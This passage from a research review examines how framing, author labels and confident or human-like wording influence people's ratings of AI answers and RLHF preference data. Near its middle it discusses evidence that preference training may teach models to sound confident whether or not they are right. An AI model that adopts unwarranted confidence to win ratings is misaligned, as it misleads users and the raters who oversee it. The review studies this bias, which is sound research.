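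The effect of the companion framing may also fade with use. Among people who watched the companion video, those who had already worked through Theta's responses rated models' cognitive capacities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who had not (p = 0.042, in an exploratory analysis). Theta was unusually bad, so the difference may be due more to meeting a faulty model than to practice. But people who rate answers for training also look for faults, and they see many more than eight answers.

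### Metaphors and descriptions

Smaller changes in wording seem to have less effect. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, gave 529 people news stories that used either anthropomorphic or computational metaphors, and found no effect on the mental capacities they attributed to language models. The participants already had a fairly definite view of ChatGPT, rating it above infants, animals and robots for thinking, and below everything except robots for experience.

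The two results are compatible. The companion video presented several minutes of argument that a model can be a social partner, whereas a metaphor in a news story passes quickly and competes for attention with the story's subject. Stone's abstract gives no effect sizes, so a slight influence remains possible. Rating instructions that call the model an "assistant" are surely closer to the news story than to the video, so this evidence suggests that such wording would hardly affect how much of a mind raters attribute to the model.

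Wording could influence people's choices without changing their beliefs about minds. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, using a task similar to a rater's. They wrote short pitches for eight pairs of imaginary products, such as two tutoring apps, and asked 954 people which product in each pair they would trust more or expect to give better output. One pitch in each pair, chosen at random, used anthropomorphic language, and the other avoided it. Because only one product in each pair was described as human-like, a liking for such descriptions could not cancel out between the two. Overall, people preferred neither kind of pitch.

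One exception was in the first of the two surveys, where pitches that portrayed a system as knowing or deciding things won about 57 per cent of the choices about personal trust. Inie and colleagues conclude that the combination of product and type of language mattered more than anthropomorphic language itself. Participants had not used the products, so they were judging what the pitches promised, and many of their comments were about how much was at stake if the product failed.

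*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (Banks and Li, 2026) tested the effect of framing on companionship, where one would expect it to matter most. Before talking to an AI companion, people read a description saying either that it had a mind or that it did not. Those told it had a mind were somewhat less sceptical about feeling connected to it, but no less sceptical about whether the relationship could enrich their lives. If an explicit statement about a companion's mind has such a limited effect on views of companionship, a passing one is unlikely to have much effect on ratings of factual answers.

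### The same text under another author's name

A much larger group of experiments uses source labels, which tell readers whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The researchers keep the text fixed and change only the label. This influences readers far more strongly than any description of a model does, because a human author actually has a mind.

In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) paired human texts with versions by three language models and asked online workers which was better. The workers compared Wikipedia introductions for readability, news summaries for relevance and clarity, and short persuasive texts for how well they supported an argument. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped. The workers made 16,200 judgements in total. Without labels, their accuracy at identifying the human text was close to chance.

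Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used the same three conditions for literary style. Their human texts came from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in ninety-nine different ways. GPT-4 produced rival versions of thirty of these, and 556 people chose which passage better matched the intended style, such as a sonnet or Cockney. Here is how often participants in the two studies chose the AI's text:

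| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| Summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% |
| Persuasion (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% |
| Literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |

Haverals and Martin measure the bias as the difference between the last two columns, which is 13.7 percentage points. The same calculation gives 32 to 37 points for Zhu and colleagues' tasks. Their headline figure is a preference of "over 30%" for texts with a human label. This is a relative increase over the unlabelled condition, equal to about 15 or 16 points.

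The Bradley-Terry formula converts these figures into scores. In the literary task, replacing an AI label with a human one raised a passage's score by roughly 0.3 points, enough to win 57 per cent of comparisons between equally good passages. In Zhu and colleagues' tasks, it raised the score by 0.7 to 0.8 points, enough to win about two-thirds. A reward model trained on such choices would learn to favour any feature of the text that correlated with the human label. Zhu and colleagues warn that this bias could affect RLHF.

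The smaller effect in the literary task is somewhat surprising, because its human label also named a famous author. It read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)", while the other label named GPT-4. Haverals and Martin tried neutral labels only on AI judges, so it is unclear how much of the effect on people came from the author being human and how much from his being famous.

One exercise suggests that labels matter less when people can check the writing against a clear rule. Queneau's lipogram avoids the letter "e" throughout, but GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. Twelve of 31 people chose GPT-4's version when the labels were correct, and only six of 33 did when it was labeled as human. The samples are tiny, but people seem to have applied the rule regardless of who they thought had written the passage.

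Faulty reasoning is harder to spot than a forbidden letter, and a human label led people to rate it more highly than an AI label did. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. Each participant saw the same source label on every comment, or no label. The fallacious comments averaged 2.53 under an AI label and 3.35 under a human label. Sound comments got similar ratings whatever the label.

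In an experiment by Nahar and colleagues, sound comments averaged about 3.8. Readers rated flawed comments about 1.3 points lower than sound ones when they thought an AI had written them, but only half a point lower when they thought a person had. This is a failure to notice errors rather than a general liking for human authors, so it would not cancel out when readers compare two comments. People who saw the label "human" or "human with AI assistance" also finished about three minutes sooner. Nahar and colleagues infer that these readers relied on the label and thought less about the argument.

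The results for unlabelled comments weaken this interpretation. Readers gave the fallacies in these comments an average rating of 2.40, lower even than under the AI label. Readers presumably assume that people write most comments on a news site, so if believing in a human author were enough to make them less critical, they should have rated the unlabelled fallacies higher. Perhaps they suspected AI anyway, or perhaps being told that a human wrote the comment worked as a kind of endorsement in a way that merely assuming so would not.

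### Labels that change little

Other experiments found weak effects or none. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked people to rate advice to a friend whose relationship was in trouble. They used fifty texts by people and fifty by GPT-4, choosing those that earlier readers had found most human. In the first experiment, with 641 participants after exclusions, authorship labels had no significant effect on ratings of overall quality or of any of three kinds of empathy.

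The researchers excluded almost a third of the original participants, who could not correctly recall what they had been told about the author. For a second experiment with 500 people, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added an icon of a person or a robot. This time the human label raised overall quality from 3.60 to 3.91 out of five, and emotional empathy, the impression that the author shared the friend's feelings, from 3.08 to 3.41. Both effects were small, about a quarter and a fifth of a standard deviation respectively. The label had no significant effect on whether the author seemed to recognise those feelings or to be motivated to help.

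The true source of the advice mattered more than the label. Readers rated GPT-4's advice about half a standard deviation higher than human advice for overall quality, and this advantage did not depend significantly on the label. So people who believed a machine had written the advice still liked the way GPT-4 wrote it.

For fiction, Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, attributed two very short stories by Anthropic's Claude to "J. Taylor", to Claude or to nobody. The 254 participants in the main analysis gave average ratings of 4.72, 4.52 and 4.37 out of seven, respectively, and the differences were not significant. As with the companion video, the labels greatly changed what participants believed about the author but hardly changed their ratings. Participants guessed that J. Taylor had spent about 148 minutes on a story and Claude about six.

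A sample this size could have missed a small effect, and the average may hide opposite reactions. Participants with a poor opinion of AI were less willing to recommend a story credited to Claude than one credited to J. Taylor, but AI enthusiasts were not.

The result was clearer for poems. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Porter and Machery in which people rated ten poems, five of them AI-generated. People told that the poems were by named poets rated their quality 0.81 points higher on a seven-point scale than people told that an AI program had written them. The named poets included Shakespeare and Dickinson, so here too the label conveyed a reputation as well as a human author.

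The arrangement of the labels probably explains some of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues put "Human Generated" and "AI Generated" side by side, which encourages readers to choose between human and AI and makes the purpose of the study easy to guess. Festor and colleagues, and Todasco and Cesare, gave each participant one label and asked for a score. But the experiments on fallacies and poems also used a single label and found substantial effects, so the arrangement cannot be the whole explanation. The studies also differed in how visible the label was, the name attached to it and how hard the text was to judge, and nobody has varied these factors together.

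### A human author and a human-like machine

Labelling a text as human-written suggests more than that its author has a mind. It also suggests that the author put in effort, has experience of life and can answer for the text. None of these follows from thinking that a chatbot has feelings. Someone may credit a model with a rich inner life and still know that it wrote a story in seconds. The benefit of a human label therefore doesn't establish that a model would get some of the same benefit by seeming more like a person.

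Readers may rate a text lower when it is labeled as AI-written because they expect AI to make things up or resent its effect on writers' jobs, without having considered whether it has a mind. Presenting the AI as more like a person might reduce that resentment, or increase it if readers saw the presentation as a trick. Most of these experiments did not measure how much of a mind readers attributed to the author, so they cannot show that this attribution changed the ratings.

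The manipulations also differ in strength. The companion video raised attributions of emotion from 1.62 to 2.15 out of seven, whereas most readers would put a human author near the top of such a scale. So if people rate relationship advice only slightly higher when they think a human wrote it, a model that seems marginally more human should not be rated much higher for that reason alone. Strong label effects are harder to use as evidence, because they may come from beliefs about effort or prestige, or from dislike of AI.

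Assigning labels also lets researchers establish that beliefs about the author affect ratings. When people guess the author themselves, their opinion of the work may instead affect the guess. In the poetry experiment, participants who were told nothing about the authors rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. They rated poems they took to be human 0.89 points higher, about as large a difference as the labels had produced, even though they rated the poems actually written by AI higher than those written by humans. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may treat their own enjoyment as evidence that a human wrote the poem.

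The same researchers found this pattern in an online test where people judged whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures. Respondents were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after adjustment for the picture and for each person's general tendency to answer "human". The adjustment cannot show whether liking a picture led people to believe it was human-made or the reverse. Asking raters afterwards how human an answer seemed has the same problem.

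### Raters who know that a machine wrote every answer

In an ordinary RLHF comparison, both answers come from a model, and the rater knows it. The contrast between human and AI authors, which produced the largest label effects, is therefore missing, and any penalty for being AI cancels out. The exception would be a dataset that mixes human and model answers, if raters could see or guess which were which. They would then favour the human answers for reasons unrelated to quality, and the reward model would learn to reward the features that distinguish human writing.

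A label that applies to both answers could still change how raters weigh them. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, readers who thought an AI had written the comments were much better at telling sound arguments from fallacious ones than readers who thought a person had. If that carries over to rating, knowing that the answers are machine-written protects raters' judgment, and developers have a reason to keep reminding them of it. The risk would be a presentation so human that raters became less critical, as they might be with a human author. The companion video gives no sign that this happens, but it never suggested that a person was writing the answers.

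Knowing the source will not stop raters from responding to human-like wording. GPT-4's relationship advice kept its advantage when it was labelled as AI, and Reeves and Nass's participants were polite to what they knew was a machine. But the label may change how raters respond to some kinds of wording more than others. In Festor and colleagues' second experiment, the AI label reduced the impression that the author shared the friend's feelings, but did not significantly reduce the impression that the author understood them. A rater who knows the source might therefore discount "I feel your pain" while still rewarding an accurate description of the user's trouble.

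Author labels may influence language models more than people when they judge text. Haverals and Martin gave their literary task to 13 language models, which chose GPT-4's passage 29.8 per cent of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1 per cent when they were swapped, a shift two and a half times as large as the human one. But the three models that Nahar and colleagues tested rated fallacies much the same under every label. A developer who uses a model to compare answers can avoid any such effect by leaving the author out of the prompt.

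## Experiments that make the same kind of answer sound more or less sure

The two answers that a rater compares can differ in wording, whereas a description of the model is the same for both. Assertiveness, meaning how confident an answer sounds whether or not it is right, could therefore affect preference data directly.

### Errors that raters miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran the experiments most like real rating work. They first collected 900 texts, most from four language models and the rest written by people. Each text summarised a news article, described a product or explained how to do something. One group of raters marked the texts for ten types of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. Another group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought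 important. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual mistakes and statements that misrepresented the request lowered it much less.

This could mean that raters care little about facts, or they may not have noticed the mistakes. The raters who looked for errors agreed closely on refusals (0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) but less closely on factual errors (0.64), which take time to check. Regressions also tend to underestimate the influence of anything measured unreliably, so part of the gap between the estimated effects of refusals and factual errors may come from measurement error.

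Anthropomorphism appears in this study only as a type of error. Raters had to mark a "scope" error in any text in which the model gave opinions, acted as if it were a person, or offered to do something it couldn't, such as making a phone call. They found this error in fewer than one text in a hundred, too few to show whether people score a model lower for acting like a person. The researchers left scope out of the second part of the study.

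In this part of the study, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions about tone. One instruction asked for answers "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if the model were unfamiliar with the topic. Another asked for authoritative, assertive and persuasive answers, as if it were very knowledgeable. Two more asked for simple or complex language, and some answers had no style instruction. This produced 1,500 answers. Separate groups of raters marked errors, scored overall quality, and judged how assertive and complex the answers were. The instructions might have changed how many errors the answers actually contained, so the researchers also checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. The table leaves out refusals.

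| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: raters | Factual errors: researchers | Request misrepresented: raters | Request misrepresented: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Raters missed errors in all three kinds of answer, but they missed far more in assertive ones. They flagged factual errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers and at less than a tenth of it in assertive answers. Raters and researchers also ranked the three kinds of answer in opposite orders. A rater who sincerely tried to choose the more accurate answer would therefore often have chosen the less accurate one. If raters had overlooked errors equally in every answer, the effect on a comparison would have been mostly noise.

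Complex language did not have this effect on raters' estimates of factual errors, so an impressive style alone is not enough to produce it. The raters also had a way to check for errors, because their instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores, and complexity at 0.53. The cautious instruction affected scores most, so raters seem to have disliked caution more than they liked assertiveness. Cautious answers scored lowest, while answers written under the assertive instruction scored only slightly higher than those written with no instruction.

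One of the attention checks suggests how this dislike could affect judgements of fact. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different prompt. Raters rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, although neither depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that raters quickly form an opinion of the whole answer, which then influences their judgement of each part. If so, some raters may have marked cautious answers as wrong because they already thought them poor.

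### What the instructions changed besides tone

Hosking and colleagues made the "expert" judgements in the table themselves. They had a hypothesis to test, and they concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The counts are also small. The published percentages fit 6 factual errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 answers with no instruction, and 14 in 57 assertive ones. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance, so it is uncertain whether the assertive answers really contained more errors. The evidence is firmer that raters reported too few errors in assertive answers relative to cautious ones. They reported only about a third as many, and the researchers found no sign in their own checks that the assertive answers were that much more accurate.

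The cautious instruction also raised the rate of refusals from 3.5 to 24 per cent. Hosking and colleagues report much the same conclusions with or without the refusals. But excluding refusals does not make the remaining answers fully comparable, because the model may have refused the harder requests. Even when it did answer, the substance could change. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model under the cautious instruction wrote that it knew little about it and described how to make ordinary gin. Under the assertive instruction, the same model gave a recipe for sloe gin. Raters had good reason to prefer that recipe regardless of its tone. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

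The correlation between assertiveness and quality is even harder to interpret because, as Hosking and colleagues acknowledge, assertive answers may seem better or good answers may seem more assertive. They made the second possibility more likely by asking raters how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, since people naturally find a good answer persuasive.

The models date from 2023 and made factual errors in about a fifth of their ordinary answers. Today's models make fewer errors, so a confident tone can hide fewer of them, but those that remain are probably harder to spot. Hosking and colleagues also noticed that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than one of the other models at the same level of rated quality. They call this preliminary because the two models also differed in other ways.

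### Changing only the phrase

Other experiments separate tone from content by changing only a few words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer to a trivia question, depending on the phrase that introduced it. These are some of the phrases:

| Opening phrase | Relied on |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's | 4% |
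| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I am sure it's | 84% |
| With high certainty it's | 92% |
| I'm completely sure it's | 92% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. The difference between 84 and 92 per cent may therefore reflect only two people's judgements, whereas the difference between 4 and 96 per cent would be about 23.

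*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) examined how models express certainty in five languages and how people respond in four of them (English, French, German and Japanese). The test of people's responses borrowed these trivia questions and used bilingual participants. They saw a hard geography question, such as the capital of Kiribati, and only the beginning of the model's reply, such as "I think it's". They then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. Across the four languages, participants relied on about 65 per cent of the replies with strongly confident openings, from 55 per cent in French to 79 per cent in Japanese.

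Whether this is too much reliance depends on how often such answers are right. When Rathi and colleagues had GPT-4o answer exam questions and state its certainty, about 15 per cent of its strongly worded answers were wrong. Relying on two-thirds of such answers does not look reckless. The researchers multiply the reliance rate by the error rate to estimate the risk that someone will rely on a wrong but confident answer. For GPT-4o, this is 7.5 per cent in English and 11.7 per cent in Japanese. But the two rates come from different questions, and the participants saw only the opening phrase of each answer, so they were bound to give it a lot of weight.

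Rathi and colleagues also point out that people tend to rely on plain statements, such as "The answer is", even more than on emphatic ones, such as "I am certain". If raters respond the same way, training would mainly teach a model to leave out its hedges.

### Whole answers, long and short

In the main experiment of *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 participants each read a model's answers to 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answer to a given question stayed the same, but its wording expressed one of three levels of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and came with a long explanation, a short one or none, making nine versions in all. The versions without an explanation differed only in the confidence they expressed.

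Participants' estimates rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure", and the statistical evidence for this was extremely strong for all three models. Longer explanations also raised the estimates. A typical long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and a typical short one had 24 to 34.

Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at judging whether it was right. In a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, participants had given the correct one the higher estimate 54 per cent of the time with long explanations and 57 per cent with no explanation. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Length is also one of the features that Cheng and colleagues' participants marked as human-like. Hosking and colleagues' raters preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem.

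*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the kind of explanation substantially changed how closely people's confidence followed their accuracy. Xu, Song and Lee (2025) had people play the word-guessing game Codenames with help from a model. Trust, satisfaction and performance were higher when the model expressed moderate uncertainty than when it expressed high or low uncertainty, however accurate the model was. Codenames players have to guess what a clue means, so a flat statement might seem rash in the game but not in an answer to a simple factual question.

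### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

If people respond to sureness because they imagine someone being sure, first-person hedges should affect them differently from impersonal ones. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional search engine, which was right on half the questions. In one group, half of the engine's answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The answers were otherwise identical.

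Participants who saw no hedges gave the same final answer as the search engine 80.9 per cent of the time. First-person hedges reduced this to 74.8 per cent and raised participants' accuracy from 63.9 to 72.8 per cent. Impersonal hedges reduced agreement to 77.6 per cent and raised accuracy to 67.9 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better.

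Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. In a direct comparison, the two hedged groups differed significantly only in how willing people were to use the system, which was lower with first-person hedges. Another analysis compared hedged and unhedged answers within each group. In that analysis, the impersonal wording had the larger effect, lowering agreement from 84.7 to 70.9 per cent. The first-person wording lowered it from 79.5 to 73.4 per cent, but this drop was not significant.

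A possible explanation for both results is that "I'm not sure" makes people warier of the system, including its unhedged answers, whereas "It's not clear" makes them doubt the particular answer. Participants' comments give this some support. About 21 per cent of those who saw first-person hedges attributed them to limitations of the system, compared with 7 per cent of those who saw impersonal ones. Those who saw impersonal hedges more often mentioned a hard question or conflicting information.

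This difference would matter when raters compare answers, because only doubt about a particular answer affects which one they choose. Based on these figures, an answer with an impersonal hedge might lose more comparisons than one with a first-person hedge, although it sounds less like a person. This is speculative, since Kim and colleagues did not have people choose between answers.

Their participants also checked less when they were given an answer. Only about 19 per cent of those who saw unhedged answers from the search engine reported doing their own internet search, compared with 93 per cent of those who had no AI. Raters always have an answer in front of them, which may be why Hosking and colleagues' raters missed so many errors despite being told to look things up.

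### A pronoun and a voice

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) varied who seemed to be speaking but not how sure the answers sounded. They showed 2,165 American adults the same 20 answers about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Each answer began "Here's what I found" for half of the participants and "Here's what the system found" for the others. Half of each group also heard a synthetic voice read the answers. Participants rated the accuracy of every answer, and at the end they rated how human-like the system was.

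The pronoun "I" had no overall effect on either rating, but it made answers about medication seem more accurate and answers about careers seem less accurate. Cohn and colleagues speculate that it made the system sound like an expert on medication but merely opinionated about careers. They also suggest that people may have stopped noticing the opening after reading it many times, so this is a weak test of a more personal style.

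Adding the voice raised both accuracy ratings and the total score for human-likeness, though the human-likeness score rose by less than one point on a scale with a maximum of 25. The voice was the only cue in this experiment that raised both, as one would expect if seeming more human made the system seem more accurate. Raters usually read answers rather than hear them, so the result is useful here mainly as evidence of that possible effect.

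A later analysis of 1,485 of the same participants makes this less convincing. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) does not independently confirm the earlier results, because it reuses their data, but it does show which of the five items in the human-likeness score changed with the voice. The voice made the system seem more human-like and more competent, but not significantly more conscious, natural or lifelike. Competence is a poor sign of anthropomorphism, since a calculator can be competent too. Including it in the score also helps explain why people who gave the system a higher score found it more trustworthy.

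The youngest adults, aged 18 to 26, gave the system lower scores than average for both human-likeness and accuracy. The oldest group, aged 58 to 77, rated it more human-like than average but its answers less accurate. If seeing a system as human-like reliably made people believe its answers, the oldest group should have rated the answers more accurate than average.

### Whether sureness needs a mind behind it

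Readers can treat confidence as evidence without imagining a mind behind it, just as people take an umbrella when the forecast gives a 90 per cent chance of rain. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal et al. in which displaying a system's confidence as a number was enough to improve people's performance.

The trivia phrases give no sign that confident wording has more effect in the first person, which one would expect if the effect depended on people perceiving a mind. People relied on "With high certainty it's" exactly as often as on "I'm completely sure it's", and they relied on the impersonal hedge as little as on the personal one. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, hedges changed how often people agreed with the search engine but not how human it seemed. Ratings of human-likeness were between 3.00 and 3.13 out of five in all three groups that saw its answers. Similarly, Kadambi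 and colleagues' participants trusted a competent chatbot much more but did not find it more human.

Rathi and colleagues' bilingual participants relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. This is especially hard to explain by saying that participants perceived a mind in the model, since they are unlikely to have perceived more of one when it replied in Japanese. Hedges are routine in Japanese, so "I think" is weaker evidence of doubt there. Participants seem to have read each phrase as they would have read it from a person speaking that language, which is a social habit of the kind Reeves and Nass described.

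However, Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhou et al. in which anthropomorphism increased reliance. Kim and colleagues warn that people may attribute social qualities to machines without being aware of it, which a questionnaire at the end of a study could miss. Their questionnaire also measured human-likeness in general, not whether participants thought the system knew things. Colombatto and colleagues had found that attributing more intelligence to a system was associated with taking more of its advice. Readers who treat "I am certain" as evidence must at least assume that the phrase is related to whether the answer is right. One could call that attributing knowledge, but this definition is too broad, since it would also cover drivers who rely on a fuel gauge.

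The confidence effect therefore probably does not require raters to perceive a mind in the model, in any sense that would count as anthropomorphism, and confident wording affects their choice directly, without the second step of the chain. If so, telling raters that a model can sound equally sure when it is wrong would correct the bias more than reminding them that it has no feelings, though instructions of either kind may not work. A stronger test would compare "I am certain" with "It is certain" in otherwise identical answers, and measure beforehand how much each rater thinks the model knows and feels.

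Trusting a confident answer is reasonable when models sound confident mainly about things they get right. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability of being right, and participants were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones in those cases. In practice the match is poor. Rathi and colleagues found GPT-4o only slightly more accurate when it used strong wording, and two Llama models no more accurate at all. They cite Zhou et al.'s suggestion that training on people's preferences is partly to blame, because people prefer answers that sound certain. If raters prefer confident answers whether or not they are right, a model trained on those ratings will learn to sound confident about everything, and readers won't be able to use its confidence to judge whether an answer is correct.

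## What preference data and user votes show about friendly, human-like answers

The largest study of whether raters favor answers that sound like a person found that such answers win slightly less than their share of comparisons. If raters reward sounding like a person, these answers should win more than their share. Preference data show what people chose when nobody was asking about anthropomorphism, whereas most of the experiments described so far used texts that researchers had written or altered to test an idea. Several large collections of preference data are public.

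### Scoring an answer by who might have said it

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, devised a score for human-like tone. (Myra Cheng also led *Dehumanizing Machines*, in which people marked whatever wording struck them as human-like.) They put "He said", "She said" or "It said" in front of an answer and used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to calculate how probable each of the resulting texts is. The score of an answer s is

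log [ (P("He said" + s) + P("She said" + s)) / P("It said" + s) ]

A positive score means the words are more typical of a particular person than of an impersonal source. For example, "Hello!" scores above zero and computer code scores below it. High-scoring texts use more pronouns, especially "I", and more warm language, while low-scoring texts are more analytical and use longer words. As a check, four students judged whether each of 120 texts seemed to come from a human-like source. They mostly agreed with one another, and the texts they judged human-like had higher scores. The students already knew the project, so they may have shared the researchers' idea of what sounds human.

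The score describes only tone, so it cannot show whether any rater attributed a mind to the model.

Cheng and colleagues applied the score to more than 400,000 examples from five collections of preferences. In all five, the preferred answers scored lower on average than the rejected ones. The gap was widest in PRISM, in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries compared answers from more than twenty models, often on contested subjects. There, rejected answers were on average about 1.08 times as likely after "he said" or "she said" as after "it said", and preferred answers about 1.04 times, a difference of 4 per cent. The paper's text swaps these two figures, but its chart and stated conclusion make the direction clear. In the other four collections the gap was 1 or 2 per cent.

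PRISM participants preferred the less human-like answers in conversations about religion, relationships, elections, popular culture and careers. When they had simply said hello, the answers they preferred were 3 per cent more human-like, but this difference was not statistically significant. The preference for less human-like answers did not differ significantly by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models. This is mildly surprising if perceiving a mind in the model drives these choices, since people vary a good deal in how much mind they perceive.

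These gaps are small, and with so many examples almost any gap would be statistically significant. The averages also don't show how often the less human-like answer won. The result is therefore weak evidence that people dislike a human-like tone, but better evidence that they don't generally reward one. If they did, the averages should have differed in the opposite direction.

### What else could produce the gap

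Three of the five datasets record people's judgements of a model's answers. These are PRISM, Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and choose the better answer. An AI supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback, and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset consists of Reddit users' votes on comments that other people wrote. Each of the first three datasets shows the same direction as the full set, so leaving out the other two would not reverse the finding.

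The score also covers only the first 300 characters of each text, roughly the first fifty words, so the finding is about how answers begin. An answer that opens with "What a great question!" gets a higher score for it, even if the rest is dry. An answer that begins with a list of facts and ends by promising to be there for the user counts as impersonal.

Length is a more serious problem. Longer texts tended to score lower on human-likeness, and raters often prefer longer answers, so human-like answers could lose simply because they are shorter. Cheng and colleagues compared answers to the same prompts, which rules out differences between topics, but they did not adjust for length.

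Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for the features raters respond to without choosing them in advance. They represented the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers, subtracted one answer's list from the other's, and trained a small network to describe each difference using about four of 32 possible features. A language model then put each feature into words. Finally, they estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, adjusting for length.

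They found that raters in HH-RLHF and PRISM disfavour informality and jokes, so length cannot fully explain the gap in those two datasets. In the Reddit data, however, informal language or slang raised a comment's chance of winning by 7 percentage points, and anecdotes or encouragement in place of practical guidance raised it by 10. Cheng and colleagues had found a preference for less human-like comments in the same source. Length may explain the contradiction, if popular comments are longer and longer comments score lower. Another possibility is that slang and a human-like opening are different things. Either way, Reddit users are judging other people, so we can infer little from their votes about how they would rate the same style from a machine.

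Refusals could also explain part of the gap, because models usually refuse and hedge in the first person. Cheng and colleagues' examples of human-like answers that lost include one that begins "I do not have a definitive view on this complex issue" and another that begins by asking the user for more context. People may have rejected these because they didn't answer the question. Movva and colleagues' results for PRISM support this. Declining to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. Asserting a definite opinion lowered it by 8, while a neutral and formal tone raised it by 9. So PRISM participants wanted information about abortion or religion, and disliked both "I have no opinion" and "I believe". Both phrases would tend to raise an answer's score for human-like tone, which may be why PRISM has the widest gap.

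Finally, weaker models may produce both the chattier answers and the worse ones. In Chatbot Arena and PRISM, the two answers usually come from different models. In one published example, a small model called Dolly said it was 30 years old when asked its age, and lost to a model that said it was an AI. In another, Llama 2 opened with a greeting and a remark about being a responsible assistant, and lost to GPT-3.5, which went straight to the requested file. A voter who preferred the better model would have made the same choices without caring about tone. This objection applies less to HH-RLHF, since Anthropic drew both answers from its own models, and the gap in that dataset is small.

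### Training a model to sound less human

A fairer test would compare answers from models that differ mainly in tone. Cheng and colleagues came close to this by retraining the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. They used direct preference optimisation to train it on 500 comparisons in which the preferred answer was the less human-like one. As a control, they trained a second copy on 500 comparisons chosen at random.

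Both copies sounded less human than the original after training. The result for the random comparisons matters more here because they were ordinary preference data, not selected for tone. That result is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts for the end of the chain. However, the comparisons came partly from UltraFeedback, so an AI supplied some of the preferences. Llama 3 was also fairly chatty to begin with, which left plenty of room for a reduction.

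The researchers then showed people answers from the original model and from the copy trained to sound less human. They used 500 prompts on which the two differed noticeably in tone, about 30 per cent of those available. Three raters judged each pair, and the majority verdict decided the winner. The less human-like answer won on 40 per cent of prompts and the original on 36 per cent, with no clear winner on the rest. The difference was not significant, and it amounts to a Bradley-Terry lead of about 0.1 points, too small to notice in a single comparison.

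Even this small lead may overstate the appeal of the impersonal tone. Almost any training on preferred answers should make a model's answers more popular, and the raters did not see answers from the copy trained on random comparisons, so some of the lead could come from the training rather than the tone. Raters therefore seem close to indifferent on average when the answers come from the same model.

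The raters' comments suggest that this average combines opposite reactions. One rater chose the original model's account of the computer industry as "More human and friendly which I prefer". Another criticized its explanation of why the sky is blue for having "bestie vibes". Raters who chose the less human-like answers often called them less wordy or more to the point. When a parent asked how to tell a five-year-old about a death in the family, the original model began by saying it was so sorry. One rater objected to a machine implying that it was sorry, "since they do not feel things".

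That comment is the clearest sign in these data of a rater thinking about a model's mind. The expression of sympathy reminded the rater that there was nobody to feel sorry, which made the rater like the answer less. The worry about grieving users involves a similar effect in the opposite direction.

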